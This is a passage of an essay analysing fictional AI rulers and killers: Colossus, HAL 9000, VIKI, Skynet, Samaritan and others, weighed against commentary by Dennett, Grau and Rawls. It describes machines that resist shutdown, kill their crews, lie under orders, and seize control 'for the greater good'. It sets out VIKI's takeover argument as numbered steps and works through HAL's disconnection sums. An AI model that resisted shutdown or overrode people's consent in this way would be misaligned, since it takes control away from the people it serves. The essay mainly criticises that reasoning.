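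However, the sum compares the killings only with doing nothing. The people in the Soviet town died because Colossus wanted a data link back at once. A machine trying to keep deaths down would have waited a day or fired its first missile at empty tundra. Colossus seems to have picked a target that would make its point, which suggests that saving lives mattered more in its speech than in its decision. The millions of future deaths are also its own forecast, which nobody else can check.

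Colossus's promises about famine and disease have better support. Within hours of making contact, the computers produce a new statement about gravitation, and Forbin thinks science is advancing by centuries in seconds. But the way Colossus might keep those promises is troubling. It orders a new computer complex on Crete, whose half a million inhabitants will have to leave. When Forbin asks how anyone could move them, it replies that it can solve the problem if man cannot. That reply is especially worrying because overpopulation is also on its list of problems to solve.

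Colossus presents obedience as a choice, but people who can refuse only by dying have about as much choice as the victim of an armed robbery. The offer is also hard to reconcile with Colossus's statement that freedom is an illusion, since there is no point in telling people the choice is theirs if they cannot really choose. Susan Calvin similarly argued that humanity had never had any say in its future, but she did not then offer people a choice.

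The comparison with human masters has more merit. Colossus takes no bribes, has no relatives to promote and gets no pleasure from humiliating people. But human tyrants grow old and can be overthrown by their generals, while Colossus is protected by a radiation barrier and is designing its own successor. Forbin has also lost much more than pride, since he can no longer decide even when to eat breakfast.

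Colossus also predicts that people will come to love it. Pynadath thinks this optimistic, although he concedes that many people may welcome a ruler who runs things efficiently. Fehlinger finds it quite believable and points to a boy among the tourists near the Colossus installation who is already wearing a Colossus T-shirt during the broadcast. Even if the prediction came true, it would not justify the takeover. Underhill ended up telling his humanoids that he was perfectly happy, and affection that develops under a ruler with the power to kill everyone is similarly poor evidence of what people would have agreed to beforehand.

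Colossus could carry out its strategy without arguing for it. Pynadath reduces that strategy to bombing anybody who does not hand over what it wants. The speech gives people reasons to stop resisting, so Colossus does not have to fight them. It also promises to extend machines into the wider fields of truth and knowledge, which goes well beyond preventing war. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* describes a machine that develops ambitions of its own. If so, its goal is less fixed than a strict cold optimiser's, although a more capable computer would also be better at keeping the peace. For most of the film, the single objective of preventing war explains what Colossus does, so "cold optimiser" is a fair description.

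According to the same entry, the film has the usual message that it is better to be human and idiotic, even at the risk of a third world war, than to surrender to machines. Forbin believes this, and his last word on whether he will love Colossus is "Never!" Jones was less sure of him and ended the novel with the same word followed by a question mark.

### What Colossus does with the world

Jones answered the question himself in two sequels. *The Fall of Colossus* (1974) takes place five years later on the Isle of Wight, which replaces the film's Crete and has lost all its original inhabitants. War has ended, and a religious movement called the Sect worships Colossus as a god. According to the publisher Hachette's summary, the machine has also banned art and keeps everyone under constant surveillance. It experiments on people to understand emotion. In one experiment that EBSCO describes, it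 tests whether an artist will give his life to try to save the *Mona Lisa*, and he does.

So the prediction of love comes true for some people, but the Sect also hunts for traitors, so it is hard to know how many others are pretending. Forbin's wife Cleo, formerly his pretend mistress, helps to lead a secret opposition. After Colossus imprisons her, Forbin joins the opposition, and they disable the machine with instructions received by radio from Mars. They then learn that Colossus had foreseen an attack from Mars and had been preparing for it. The first sequel ends with the Martians arriving at an Earth without its defender, which partly vindicates Colossus.

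In *Colossus and the Crab* (1977), the Martians demand half the world's oxygen, which would kill a quarter of its population. Forbin's allies restart Colossus to stop them, but it decides to let them go ahead because it has calculated that the Sun will one day engulf the Earth but not Mars, and that humanity will then need Mars as a refuge. Forbin dies destroying the oxygen collector. Colossus and the Martians then work out a slower method that does not disrupt life on Earth.

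This is the clearest failure of its greater-good reasoning in the trilogy. Colossus was ready to sacrifice a quarter of humanity for a benefit billions of years away, and it looked for a far less harmful plan only after one man refused. Jones does not seem to have drawn that lesson. By the end, Colossus is humanity's guardian until people learn to guard themselves, a far kinder conclusion than Forbin's "Never?" The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Jones, D F* criticizes the sequels for diluting the first book's warning, and the revelation that the moons of Mars are alive makes that criticism hard to dispute.

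### Relatives with other motives

Alpha 60, the computer in Jean-Luc Godard's film *Alphaville* (1965), resembles Colossus but was not derived from it, since the film came out a year before Jones's novel. It governs a city in which emotion is a crime. Words for feelings disappear from the dictionary, and gunmen execute a man at a swimming pool because he wept when his wife died. Colossus uses logic to prevent war and would not care about people's feelings provided the missiles stayed where they were, whereas Alpha 60 treats logical behaviour as the goal. Alpha 60 is therefore an optimiser with an unusually intrusive objective, because every private feeling counts against it. A secret agent defeats it with a riddle that only someone who understood poetry could solve.

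AM, from Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", has nearly the same origin as Colossus. The United States, Russia and China each build a computer to manage a war too complicated for people, and the machines join into one mind. AM then kills everyone except five people, whom it tortures. It hates humanity for giving it a mind it can use only for war. When four of the captives escape by dying, it turns the last into a soft creature that cannot harm itself. The humanoids also prevented suicide, but they would stop if their Directive no longer required it. AM prevents it because it enjoys his suffering.

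In *WarGames* (1983), too many American missile crews fail to turn their keys during a drill, so officials take the launch decision away from people and give it to a computer. A teenager breaks into the computer and starts what he thinks is a game of nuclear war. The computer keeps playing after he stops, and tries to find the real launch codes. The characters get it to play noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that neither side can win. It then simulates every nuclear war it can, finds no winner in any of them, and stops trying to launch the missiles.

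This is the learning war machine that Wiener worried about, but here its learning happens to lead to a safe outcome. Its objective is still to win, and it changes its behaviour only because it has learned that this particular game cannot be won. If one of the simulations had produced a winner, nothing in its objective would have held it back, and the pleas of the people in the control room would have made no difference.

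The first two *Terminator* films explain Skynet's attack on humanity differently. In *The Terminator* (1984), Kyle Reese, a soldier from the future, describes Skynet as a defence network that people trusted to run everything. He says it came to see all humans as a threat and decided to exterminate them in a microsecond. In the better-known account, from the 1991 sequel, Skynet becomes self-aware, its operators panic and try to shut it down, and it fires missiles at Russia because it knows that the Russian counterattack will destroy its enemies at home.

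This resembles the off-switch argument, except that the films never identify an objective that staying on would serve. If Skynet's task was to defend the United States, killing Americans defeated the purpose. If its task was to eliminate threats, and its designers forgot to exempt themselves, it is an optimiser like Colossus with a worse-defined goal. It could also simply value its own survival. James Cameron, who directed both films, knew about Colossus. According to RetroVision, he greeted Eric Braeden, who had played Forbin, on the set of *Titanic* with the word "Never". That shows a fondness for the older film, but it doesn't establish that Skynet acts for the same reasons as Colossus.

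The Entity, in *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025), is a recent descendant whose motive is explained even less. It spreads through computer networks and captures eight of the world's nine nuclear arsenals without being given control of any, helped by a doomsday cult that recalls the Sect. According to GamesRadar+'s *Mission*, a guide to the ending, the Entity plans to start a nuclear war, wipe out humanity and survive in a data vault in South Africa, though the guide describes the plot as murky at this point. According to The Federalist's *Why Mission Impossible The Final Reckoning Should Have Killed Off Ethan Hunt* (2025), the film never makes the motive clear.

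A wish to survive explains why the Entity demands access to the vault, but not the war, which is the main reason it needs a vault. It might want to remove the only people who can destroy it, as Skynet did, but the plot does not confirm this. Colossus explained its purpose when Forbin asked, but the Entity's reason for wanting an empty world is unknown, so one cannot say whether it is optimising anything.

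## HAL 9000 and the disputed reason for his killings

HAL 9000 is probably the most famous computer in fiction to kill people, but his motive is far less clear than that of Colossus, which explains itself to the whole world on television. HAL explains himself in only a couple of sentences, through a locked door, after killing four of the five men in his care. The film, *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), never confirms that he is telling the truth. Stanley Kubrick, who directed it, and the novelist Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote it with him, explained the killings differently.

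### What happens on the way to Jupiter

The spaceship Discovery carries David Bowman, Frank Poole and three scientists, who are to hibernate until the ship nears Jupiter. The ship's computer, HAL, runs everything on board. In a BBC interview that Filmsite's *2001* transcribes, he says that no 9000 computer has ever made a mistake or distorted information, and that he enjoys working with people. He is also keeping a secret from Bowman and Poole. Discovery is following a signal sent towards Jupiter by an object that aliens buried on the Moon.

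HAL admires Bowman's sketches and asks whether he is having second thoughts about the mission. He says he finds parts of it odd, such as the rumours of something dug up on the Moon and the separate training of the three scientists. Bowman guesses that HAL is working on a psychological report on the crew. HAL admits it, apologises, and suddenly announces that the AE-35 unit, a part of the antenna that keeps the ship in touch with Earth, will fail within 72 hours.

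Bowman goes outside to replace the unit and can find nothing wrong with the old one. HAL suggests putting it back and letting it fail to trace the cause. Mission Control then reports that, according to an identical 9000 computer on Earth with the same data, HAL is mistaken. HAL blames human error. Bowman and Poole shut themselves in a soundproof pod to talk, but HAL reads their lips through the window. They agree that, if the unit keeps working, they will have to disconnect HAL's higher functions and continue under the control of computers on the ground, though Bowman isn't sure what HAL would think about that.

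When Poole goes out to put the unit back, HAL kills him with the pod. Bowman asks what happened, and in NYU's synopsis HAL replies that he doesn't know. Bowman hurries after the body in another pod without his helmet. While he is away, HAL turns off the life support of the three sleeping scientists. Bowman returns and orders HAL to open the pod bay doors, and HAL says he is sorry but he is afraid he can't. According to a University of Illinois transcript, HAL explains, "This mission is too important for me to allow you to jeopardize it." He adds that he knows about the plan to disconnect him and cannot allow that either.

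Bowman blasts his way in through an emergency airlock and starts removing HAL's memory, one module at a time. HAL asks Bowman what he thinks he is doing and suggests he take a stress pill. HAL admits he has made some poor decisions but insists he still has the greatest enthusiasm for the mission. He says he is afraid and his mind is going, and he ends by singing "Daisy Bell". His shutdown triggers a recording in which Heywood Floyd, an official on Earth, finally tells Bowman the purpose of the mission.

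### "Too important"

If HAL means what he says at the door, he is a cold optimiser. His objective is the mission, and he gets rid of the crew because they planned to switch off the machine that was running it. Staying switched on is only a means to completing the mission, as in the off-switch argument. This reading explains his composure and his patience in waiting until Bowman has left the ship. It fits an early version of the story even better. In The Script Savant's *2001 A Space Odyssey*, a draft screenplay from December 1965, HAL remarks after Poole's death that it is a bad break, "but it won't substantially affect the mission".

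HAL's killing of the sleeping scientists is harder to explain. They were the survey team for Jupiter and had threatened nobody. HAL may have expected them to side with Bowman once they woke, or believed that he could do their work himself, but the film confirms neither. The antenna fault is also puzzling. If HAL invented it to cut the ship off from Earth, it is strange that he then proposed a test that could expose him. Bowman takes the proposal as a sign of integrity, but Poole replies that it would be one only if HAL knew he was wrong.

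The mission could have continued without HAL, under the control of computers on the ground. Suppose it has a 95 per cent chance of success under a sound HAL and a 30 per cent chance under a defective one. The ground computers might manage 80 per cent, since their signals take a long time to reach the ship. A machine designed only to complete the mission should accept disconnection once the chance that it is defective exceeds about 23 per cent. HAL and his twin drew opposite conclusions from the same data, so at least one of them was wrong, and Bowman's inspection supported the twin. With these figures, such a machine in HAL's place would have told the crew how to disconnect it.

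The figures are invented, and HAL could defend himself with different ones. If the ground computers had only a 40 per cent chance of success, the threshold would rise to about 85 per cent. But HAL never seems to consider that he might be defective. He tells the astronauts that there is no question about it and that such discrepancies have always been due to human error.

### A machine that could not be wrong

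Kubrick thought the main issue was HAL's inability to accept evidence that he was fallible. When Joseph Gelmis asked him in *The Film Director as Superstar* why the computer was more emotional than the human beings, Kubrick answered that this inability had caused "an acute emotional crisis", which he compared to a nervous breakdown. He also said most advanced computer theorists believed that a machine more intelligent than man and able to learn from experience would inevitably develop fear, love, hate and envy.

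Kubrick's account explains the timing well. Poole dies on his way to put the unit back, before the test can show whether HAL was right. If the unit had worked for another three days, it would have proved HAL wrong. A breakdown also makes the killing of the sleepers less surprising, but it is a rather weak explanation because it can explain almost any behaviour.

It doesn't say where the original mistake came from. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1996), in *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, suggests that a mistake needs no special cause. HAL's name stands for a "heuristically programmed" computer, and heuristic programs save time by ignoring most possibilities, so they can always miss something. Dennett considers HAL's supposed infallibility the weakest point in Clarke's science fiction, and cites Alan Turing's remark that a machine expected to be infallible cannot also be intelligent. HAL may also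 have made a mistake before the one about the antenna. Filmsite points out that HAL names the wrong square when he announces checkmate against Poole, who resigns without checking. That could be a clue from Kubrick, who was a strong chess player, or a slip in the script.

Kubrick sometimes declined to explain HAL. When Charlie Kohler interviewed him for the magazine *EYE* a few days after the film opened and asked why HAL should rebel, Kubrick said he didn't like to interpret the story. He told Gelmis that the film becomes anything the viewer sees in it. Even so, his explanation was more than an improvised answer to critics. *What was HAL?* (Abrams, 2017) quotes a February 1966 script, apparently written mostly by Kubrick, that describes HAL as a conscious being "capable of pain and pleasure".

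### Orders to lie

Clarke's novel, published in July 1968, three months after the film, attributes the killings to HAL's orders. His makers built him to be truthful, then told him to hide the purpose of the mission from Bowman and Poole. In a passage Dennett quotes, this conflict slowly destroys HAL's integrity. He begins to make mistakes but would have denied it, like a neurotic who cannot see his own symptoms. When the crew threaten to disconnect him, he decides to remove the source of his frustrations, "without rancor--but without pity", and continue the mission alone, as his emergency orders allow.

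The draft of December 1965, which Clarke wrote with Kubrick, already explains HAL's breakdown as the result of being made to lie, so Clarke did not add this explanation after the film. After the shutdown, an expert called Simonson plays Bowman an old recording in which Poole asks HAL whether the mission is only a continuation of the space programme, and HAL says that it is. Simonson explains that this was a lie. HAL was programmed to be truthful about everything else, and the contradiction gave him something like neurotic symptoms. These centred on the link with Earth, perhaps because he blamed Earth for his orders. The final trigger was the threat of disconnection, which must have seemed to him like death. Simonson finds it hard to blame HAL, since "We have ordered him to disobey his conscience", but he calls his theory very speculative.

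The theory explains why the imaginary fault was in the antenna rather than another part of the ship. It also explains why HAL discusses the oddities of the mission with Bowman just before he reports the fault. If Bowman had guessed the secret, HAL would no longer have had to keep it. The theory doesn't explain the step from neurotic symptoms to murder. Simonson attributes that step to HAL's fear of disconnection, which is close to Kubrick's idea of an emotional crisis.

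Kubrick cut most of this. He also tried a second HAL, and The Register's *2001* (2018) prints part of the scene. The second computer tells Bowman that he is right to disconnect HAL, who has become "dangerously unreliable". Archives Hub's *Stanley Kubrick* describes the second machine as a way to explain what the first was doing. The finished film has neither the second HAL nor Simonson, and only Floyd's recording shows that HAL was keeping a secret. Someone who has seen only the film could suspect that the secret caused the trouble but could not be sure.

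In Clarke's sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982), which Peter Hyams filmed in 1984, HAL's creator, Dr Chandra, restarts him and concludes that orders to lie had made HAL paranoid. In the novel those orders came from Floyd, while the film clears Floyd and blames the White House. HAL later learns that helping another crew to escape will probably destroy him, and he helps them anyway. This makes it unlikely that he values his own survival above everything else, and suggests that people could have gained his cooperation in *2001* by being honest with him. But this is evidence of how Clarke later imagined HAL, and Kubrick had no part in the sequel.

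In a popular summary of this explanation, HAL kills the crew because he has to tell them the truth and also keep the secret from them, and with no crew he can obey both instructions. He is exploiting a loophole, which is a colder motive than neurosis. But this motive doesn't explain why he kills the sleeping crew members. In the 1965 draft, their commander, Kaminsky, already knew the secret and was going to reveal it when he woke, so killing him didn't save HAL from having to lie.

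Kubrick and Clarke both describe HAL as disturbed, and their explanations are compatible. The order to lie could have caused his first mistake, and his inability to admit it could have led him from a faulty report to killing. He would be a cold optimiser only if he had killed for the mission or because of the loophole. If he didn't, "too important" is the reason he gives Bowman, and perhaps himself, rather than the cause. On this reading, the crew's own government disregarded their consent before HAL did, by letting Bowman and Poole agree to fly to Jupiter without telling them why.

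### IBM, Minsky and Good

Kubrick wanted experts to find HAL believable. BFI's *Stanley Kubrick seeks ‘mad computer expert’* records that on 22 September 1965 he asked his colleague Roger Caras whether IBM could lend him a mad computer expert with an eye on the future to advise on dialogue and jargon. IBM provided equipment and technical help, and according to Abrams it also produced an elaborate design for Athena, the female computer that HAL replaced. Kubrick rejected the design.

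In August 1966 Kubrick asked Caras whether IBM knew that one of the film's main themes was "a psychotic computer", because he did not want the company to feel swindled. Caras replied that he had told IBM plainly that HAL causes human deaths, and that it did not object as long as nobody connected its name with the failure. Abrams says IBM still demanded that its logos be removed from Discovery's instrument panels and advised its employees not to see the film.

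Moving each letter of HAL forward by one gives IBM. Abrams cites a calculation that the odds against a chance match are 8,788 to 1, which is roughly the result of counting the two names one step from IBM, HAL and JCN, among the 17,576 possible three-letter combinations. The calculation assumes that the name was chosen at random, which it was not. Kubrick and Clarke said it came from "heuristic" and "algorithmic", and Kubrick told Kohler that the match was pure coincidence. His denial is believable because he was taking care at the time not to embarrass IBM.

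Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research at MIT, advised Kubrick on the set. Kubrick also consulted I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking and who in 1965 published an essay on "the first ultraintelligent machine". Kubrick used nearly the same phrase when he told Kohler that computer experts broadly agreed about the idea. These advisers lent credibility to a talking, learning computer. Their involvement suggests that Kubrick meant HAL's emotions and breakdown as a forecast based on what he took to be expert opinion, but it doesn't show which explanation of the killings is right.

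### Whether HAL could be guilty of murder

Dennett asks whether a court could convict HAL of murder. English and American law requires *mens rea*, a guilty mind, but a killer can have one without feeling anything. Dennett thinks that even Mr Spock, the unemotional officer in *Star Trek*, would be capable of it, because it depends on having the right kind of purposes and beliefs. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in a game of chess in 1996, has these in a minimal sense, since one can predict its moves by supposing that it wants to win. Dennett considers that insufficient for moral responsibility, which also requires beliefs and desires about one's own beliefs and desires. HAL seems to have these too, since he notices when something puzzles him and complains that he can't put certain rumours out of his mind.

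HAL could therefore be guilty, unless he has one of the excuses that the law allows people. Dennett first considers insanity, which would diminish HAL's responsibility if the stress of the mission upset his emotions, or whatever he has in their place. Another possible excuse is brainwashing, which Dennett tests for by asking whether the agent can still respond to new evidence. Dennett sees HAL's mistake as the only sign that HAL might fail this test. HAL's response to his twin's report is a better sign, since he dismisses the report without offering any evidence of his own.

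Dennett's best defence of HAL is duress. Bowman and Poole were planning to put him into an indefinite coma against his will. Dennett regards this as assault but not murder, because Bowman removes the memory modules without smashing them. HAL may not have known that the coma could be reversed. If he also believed that the mission mattered most and would fail without him, he faced the same dilemma as a person with those beliefs, though Dennett admits that we can't be sure what grounds HAL had for believing this.

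Self-defence might justify killing Poole, but not the three men in hibernation, who were no danger to HAL and could have stayed asleep while he argued with Bowman. HAL could also have told the astronauts what he had seen them say and asked them to wait for the test, a peaceful option that people who kill in self-defence usually lack. A jury that believed Kubrick's or Clarke's explanation would probably find HAL insane, but one that believed what HAL himself said about the mission would have the strongest grounds for convicting him.

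### The calm voice

HAL's reputation for coldness comes largely from his voice. Time calls the story a "cool, calm man-vs.-machine murder plot" and describes HAL's pleas for mercy as monotone. The Independent's *Story of the Scene* describes the "sinister coolness" of his question about what Dave is doing. But Kubrick settled on this voice late, after first recording the American actor Martin Balsam. Balsam's son, quoted in Neatorama's *The Original Version Hal 9000 Didnt Have a Calm Voice At All* (2018), recalled that the performance was realistic and human, with crying in the shutdown scene.

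Kubrick replaced Balsam with the Canadian Douglas Rain. The reason he gave Gelmis was accent, not emotion. He said Balsam sounded too colloquially American and Rain had the bland accent the part needed. The directions for Rain's recording, some of which appear in Boing Boing's *I'm sorry, Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that* (2018), include sounding "a little more concerned" and trying a line "closer and more depressed". Kubrick toned down HAL's emotions but did not ask for them to be removed.

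Early audiences noticed HAL's emotions. Gelmis assumed in his question that the computer was more emotional than the astronauts, and Abrams describes a parody in *Mad* magazine in which the dying HAL reproaches Bowman, like a neglected mother, for never telephoning. Fifty years later a New York Times article, reprinted by WRAL as *HAL 9000 Wasn’t Always So Eerily Calm*, still called HAL the film's "most expressive and emotional figure". HAL seems more emotional partly by contrast with Bowman, who has a flat manner, chats little and eats his dinner while watching his own television interview.

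HAL's reputation for coldness does fit the killings of the scientists. Nobody speaks, the lines on the monitors go flat, and a screen displays "Life Functions Terminated". Abrams quotes a critic who calls it "an antiseptic, emotionless murder", and it is as cold as anything Colossus does. USC's *2001* points out that Kubrick then reverses the roles. HAL begs while Bowman dismantles him almost without a word.

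The film gives better grounds for thinking that HAL panicked than for thinking that he worked out the best way to reach Jupiter. His begging could be a calculation, because a machine that wanted to finish the mission would try anything that might make Bowman stop. But HAL argues badly for a machine that is calculating. In the 1965 draft he makes the serious argument that without him and without contact with Earth, the ship will become a helpless derelict. In the film he talks about how he feels instead. Bowman's doubt that anyone can truthfully say whether HAL has real feelings still applies at the end.

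## VIKI and Samaritan: ruling for the greater good

In his novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), Asimov turned Susan Calvin's guess about the Machines in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) into a formal rule. The Zeroth Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure humanity or, through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm. It ranks above the First Law, so a robot may injure or kill a person if humanity's safety requires it.

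The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *laws of robotics* notes that Asimov's Machines of 1950 broke the First Law only by doing very slight harm. Two later machines reason in much the same way and do far more harm. VIKI, in the film *I, Robot* (2004), puts a city under curfew with an army of household robots. Samaritan, in the television series *Person of Interest* (2011–2016), rules in secret and has people killed.

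### How two robots arrived at the Zeroth Law

The robots in Asimov's novel are R. Daneel Olivaw and his friend R. Giskard Reventlov, who can secretly read and alter minds. They discover that the roboticist Amadiro and his apprentice, Mandamus, intend to make the Earth's crust radioactive. The First Law prevents the robots from attacking either man. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, quotes one robot complaining that it senses a catastrophe coming but can only follow the Laws.

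They find a solution by considering how a robot defines "human". A manufacturer could build a robot that recognised only some people as human, perhaps by their accent, and that robot could hurt everybody else without breaking the First Law. One of the robots starts to say that if people can change the Laws, perhaps robots can too, but the idea conflicts so badly with its programming that it cannot finish the sentence. Later, faced with an urgent threat, Daneel concludes that humanity as a whole matters more than a single human being, and states the new law. No engineer installs the law; as Inaba (2023) emphasises in *Isaac Asimov and the Current State of Space Science Fiction*, it comes out of a conversation between robots.

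A human roboticist, Vasilia, immediately objects that humanity is an abstraction. She asks whether the robots can point to it, or see an injury to it as they could see an injury to a person. The robots reply that they can point to it, because Giskard can detect the hum of mental activity from the Earth's whole population. Clarke wonders whether robots that learn to handle abstractions will inevitably become good at sophistry. The robots' reply misses the point, because hearing a crowd does not tell anyone what will be good for it in 200 years. Giskard then makes Vasilia forget that he is telepathic, so she cannot warn anybody.

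One of the robots makes a better objection, that the First Law deals with individuals and certainties while the Zeroth Law deals with "vague groups and probabilities". Suppose a robot estimates that killing an official would reduce the risk of human extinction by one in a billion. With eight billion people alive, that would save eight lives on average, so the killing appears worthwhile. A robot that ranked the Zeroth Law strictly above the First would kill the official even for a reduction of one in a trillion, though nobody could tell either estimate from a guess.

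Giskard has to act on such a guess. He alters Amadiro's brain to stop him, but allows Mandamus to go ahead with a slower version of the plan, which will make the Earth uninhabitable over many decades. He believes that people forced to leave will settle the galaxy with new energy. He then erases Mandamus's memory of doing it. But Giskard has violated the First Law for a benefit he cannot be sure of, and the strain destroys his brain. Before it fails, he passes his telepathy to Daneel.

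The critic David Langford, reviewing the novel in 1987, said the new law more or less meant that the end justifies the means, and complained that Asimov didn't seem even mildly worried by this. Giskard's death suggests that Asimov was a little worried. But in Asimov's later history of the galaxy, Giskard turns out to be right about the settlers, and the billions of people who lose their planet never find out that a robot made the decision.

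In *Foundation and Earth* (1986), Daneel admits that the robots could never decide in practice what would injure humanity. Inaba describes how Asimov's robots first tend towards merciful dictatorship, then withdraw because their help is making people weak. Daneel stays behind in hiding to watch over humanity and intervene if necessary. His withdrawal gives people back their independence in daily life, but they cannot refuse him because they do not know he is there.

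The law sounds easier to apply in the television series *Foundation*. Looper's *Foundation Season 3* quotes the robot Demerzel, who says it puts "humanity as a whole over the fate of any one human". In that wording, a robot only has to weigh all of humanity against one person. Giskard could clearly see the man in front of him, but he could only guess at humanity's fate.

### VIKI's argument

In the film *I, Robot*, VIKI (Virtual Interactive Kinetic Intelligence) is the central computer of U.S. Robotics, whose humanoid robots do chores all over Chicago in 2035. She takes control of the newest model, the NS-5, and uses it to order people indoors and overpower those who resist. Three characters get into the company's headquarters to stop her: Del Spooner, a detective who distrusts robots; Susan Calvin, much younger here than in Asimov's stories; and Sonny, an NS-5 who can choose to disobey the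 Three Laws.

Mukerji's *Why moral philosophers should watch sci-fi movies* quotes a speech in which VIKI says that people have asked robots to keep them safe, yet go on waging wars, poisoning the Earth and inventing new ways to destroy themselves. She concludes, "You cannot be trusted with your own survival." When Calvin objects that she is breaking the Three Laws, VIKI replies that the Laws are all that guide her. She says that some humans must be sacrificed to protect humanity, and that people must give up some freedoms to secure their future, because they are like children and robots must save them from themselves.

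Mukerji agrees with Calvin that the Three Laws do not permit what VIKI is doing. VIKI seems to be following the Zeroth Law, which nobody in the film mentions. She believes, or says she believes, that she is only interpreting an existing law correctly, whereas Daneel knew that he was adding a law and argued about it with his friend.

Her reasoning comes to this:

1. If people remain free, their wars and pollution will destroy humanity.
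2. Robots can prevent this, but only by taking control.
3. Taking control will cost some people their lives and everybody some freedom, but the extinction of humanity would cost far more.
4. The right action is the one with the smallest total loss, whoever has to bear it.
5. People will refuse, but their refusal does not count, because they are no more competent to decide than children are.
6. So the robots should take control without asking.

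Colossus made several of the same claims in its broadcast. VIKI's argument is tidier, and she doesn't promise scientific progress or love to win people over.

### Whether the prediction is true

In *There is no ‘I’ in ‘Robot’*, Grau (2009) considers VIKI a utilitarian, someone who judges an action by whether it produces the greatest total happiness for everyone it affects, and he calls her a good one. He argues that the film gives no reason to think her calculations are wrong, and that her robots appear to use no more force than they need. One of the robots says they are trying to avoid human losses during the transition.

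The film gives no reason to think VIKI's calculations are right. She cites wars and pollution, which are real problems, but predicts extinction from them without giving a date or a probability. The film's Chicago is busy and prosperous. She never explains why robots could not help in some other way. A computer with her abilities could publish its forecast, design cleaner factories, or refuse to let its robots build weapons. These measures might fail, but she has not tried them, so she cannot know that only a takeover will work.

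VIKI's restraint is also doubtful. No robot kills anyone on screen during the takeover, but Spooner and Calvin find the head of U.S. Robotics dead in his office. Before that, VIKI's machines try several times to kill Spooner. He is investigating a death at the company and might find her out, but he is not waging war or polluting anything. If VIKI counts such killings as part of saving humanity, she is treating anyone who gets in her way as a danger to the species.

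### Whether lives can be added up

One can accept VIKI's forecast and still reject her way of deciding. Grau uses a familiar example from moral philosophy, in which a doctor kills one healthy, lonely person and uses his organs to save five others. The total good is greater, but most people think the doctor has done something terrible. Grau explains this with the philosopher John Rawls's objection that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". Someone may sensibly accept a painful operation now for better health later, because the same person gets the pain and the benefit, but the man killed for his organs gets no benefit from the five recoveries.

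A defender of VIKI could answer that far more lives are at stake in her case. Many people who would never let the doctor kill one patient to save five might let a government shoot down a hijacked airliner, or sacrifice a village if the alternative really were the end of humanity. This position is reasonable, but it makes her forecast more important. If only an extreme emergency can justify the sacrifice, VIKI needs very good evidence that there is one, and her speech doesn't provide it.

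Rawls's point applies to the people VIKI's robots kill, who lose everything for the benefit of others, but not to most of the people she locks indoors. If she is right, they would have died in the catastrophe too, so she is taking their freedom for their own benefit. This is paternalism, which needs a different objection from Rawls's.

### Whether people may refuse

Grau thinks complaints about paternalism are justified, but says it offends people largely because paternalists often don't have the other person's best interests in mind. VIKI apparently does have humanity's best interests in mind, so if Grau is right about the main source of offence, there is little reason to object to her paternalism.

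More remains than he allows. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who has refused, even if the refusal is a mistake and the surgeon means well. VIKI avoids this rule by denying that people are competent. She judges humanity by what it has done as a whole, then applies that judgment to each person, so a Chicago schoolteacher is put under curfew because governments have started wars.

VIKI's comparison of people to children does little to justify her rule. Parents have authority for a limited time and are supposed to prepare the child to live without them. VIKI has no plan for people to grow up, and no one could prove to her that they had, because she would take a demand for freedom as a sign that they were still a danger to themselves. Williamson's humanoids treat Underhill the same way.

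### "Too heartless"

Sonny pretends to side with VIKI, then turns against her. When she asks whether he sees the logic of her plan, he says that he does, but that it seems too heartless. He doesn't say which step of her argument is false, and if he accepts every step but rejects the conclusion, he is being inconsistent. A more charitable reading is that he has noticed something missing from her calculation and has no better word for it than "heartless."

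What is missing depends on whose heart he means, and Spooner would say it is the robot's. Years earlier, a robot pulled him from a sinking car instead of a young girl because it estimated his chance of survival at 45 per cent and hers at 11. Spooner thinks that 11 per cent was more than enough and that a human being would have known it. In terms of lives saved, the robot was clearly right. Counting expected years of life would have led to the same choice, since a girl with 70 years ahead of her would have scored 7.7 and a man with 40 would have scored 18.

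Grau therefore thinks Spooner objects to the robot's doing arithmetic at all, rather than to the arithmetic itself. He compares this with an argument by the philosopher Bernard Williams. In Williams's example, a man who sees his wife and a stranger in danger should save his wife because she is his wife. If he first checks whether morality permits him to prefer her, he has had "one thought too many". Williams meant that impartial moral theories alienate people from the attachments that make their lives worth living.

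Grau sees that this is a poor argument against robots. A robot need not have a wife or any project of its own, and engineers can leave out whatever would make impartiality painful for it. He thinks they may even have a duty to do so. But changing the robot does not change the position of the person it sacrifices. "Heartless" is a good objection to VIKI if it means that she treats the people she kills as entries in a total, which is Rawls's objection in plainer language. If it means only that she calculates without feeling, it describes her character and does not refute her argument.

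Calvin is then about to fall to her death while Sonny is carrying the means to destroy VIKI, and Spooner shouts at him to save her. Sonny does, and the film makes his choice easier to approve of by having Spooner destroy VIKI himself. If Spooner had failed, Sonny would have saved one woman and left every city under curfew, and the audience might have felt less sure that he had done right.

### The Machine and Samaritan

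*Person of Interest* continues the same argument over five seasons, with a machine on each side. Harold Finch, a reclusive billionaire programmer, has built a computer called the Machine that watches everyone through cameras and telephones and warns the American government of terrorist attacks. It also foresees ordinary murders. The government ignores those, so Finch and a few helpers, including former CIA officer John Reese and former government assassin Sameen Shaw, try to prevent them.

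Finch is frightened of what he has made and has limited it severely. The Machine gives his team only a person's Social Security number, not whether that person is going to kill or be killed. The team has to find out the rest and decide what to do. Finch also made the Machine delete its memories every night, but it set up a company whose employees type them back in each day.

Its rival, Samaritan, has no such limits. John Greer, a former British spy who runs a company called Decima Technologies, gets it access to the government's surveillance feeds at the end of the third season. When Samaritan asks for his commands, Greer replies that it should be giving the commands. He believes that people have governed themselves badly and that a machine would do better. He is free to give up his own say, but he also gives up everyone else's. Officials believe they are getting a tool for catching terrorists,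 and the public doesn't know that Samaritan exists.

In "The Cold War" (2014), Samaritan prevents crime in New York for a day and unleashes disorder the next, to bring the Machine out of hiding. The two computers then talk through a woman and a small boy. Samaritan argues, much as VIKI does, that people will destroy themselves unless someone imposes order on them.

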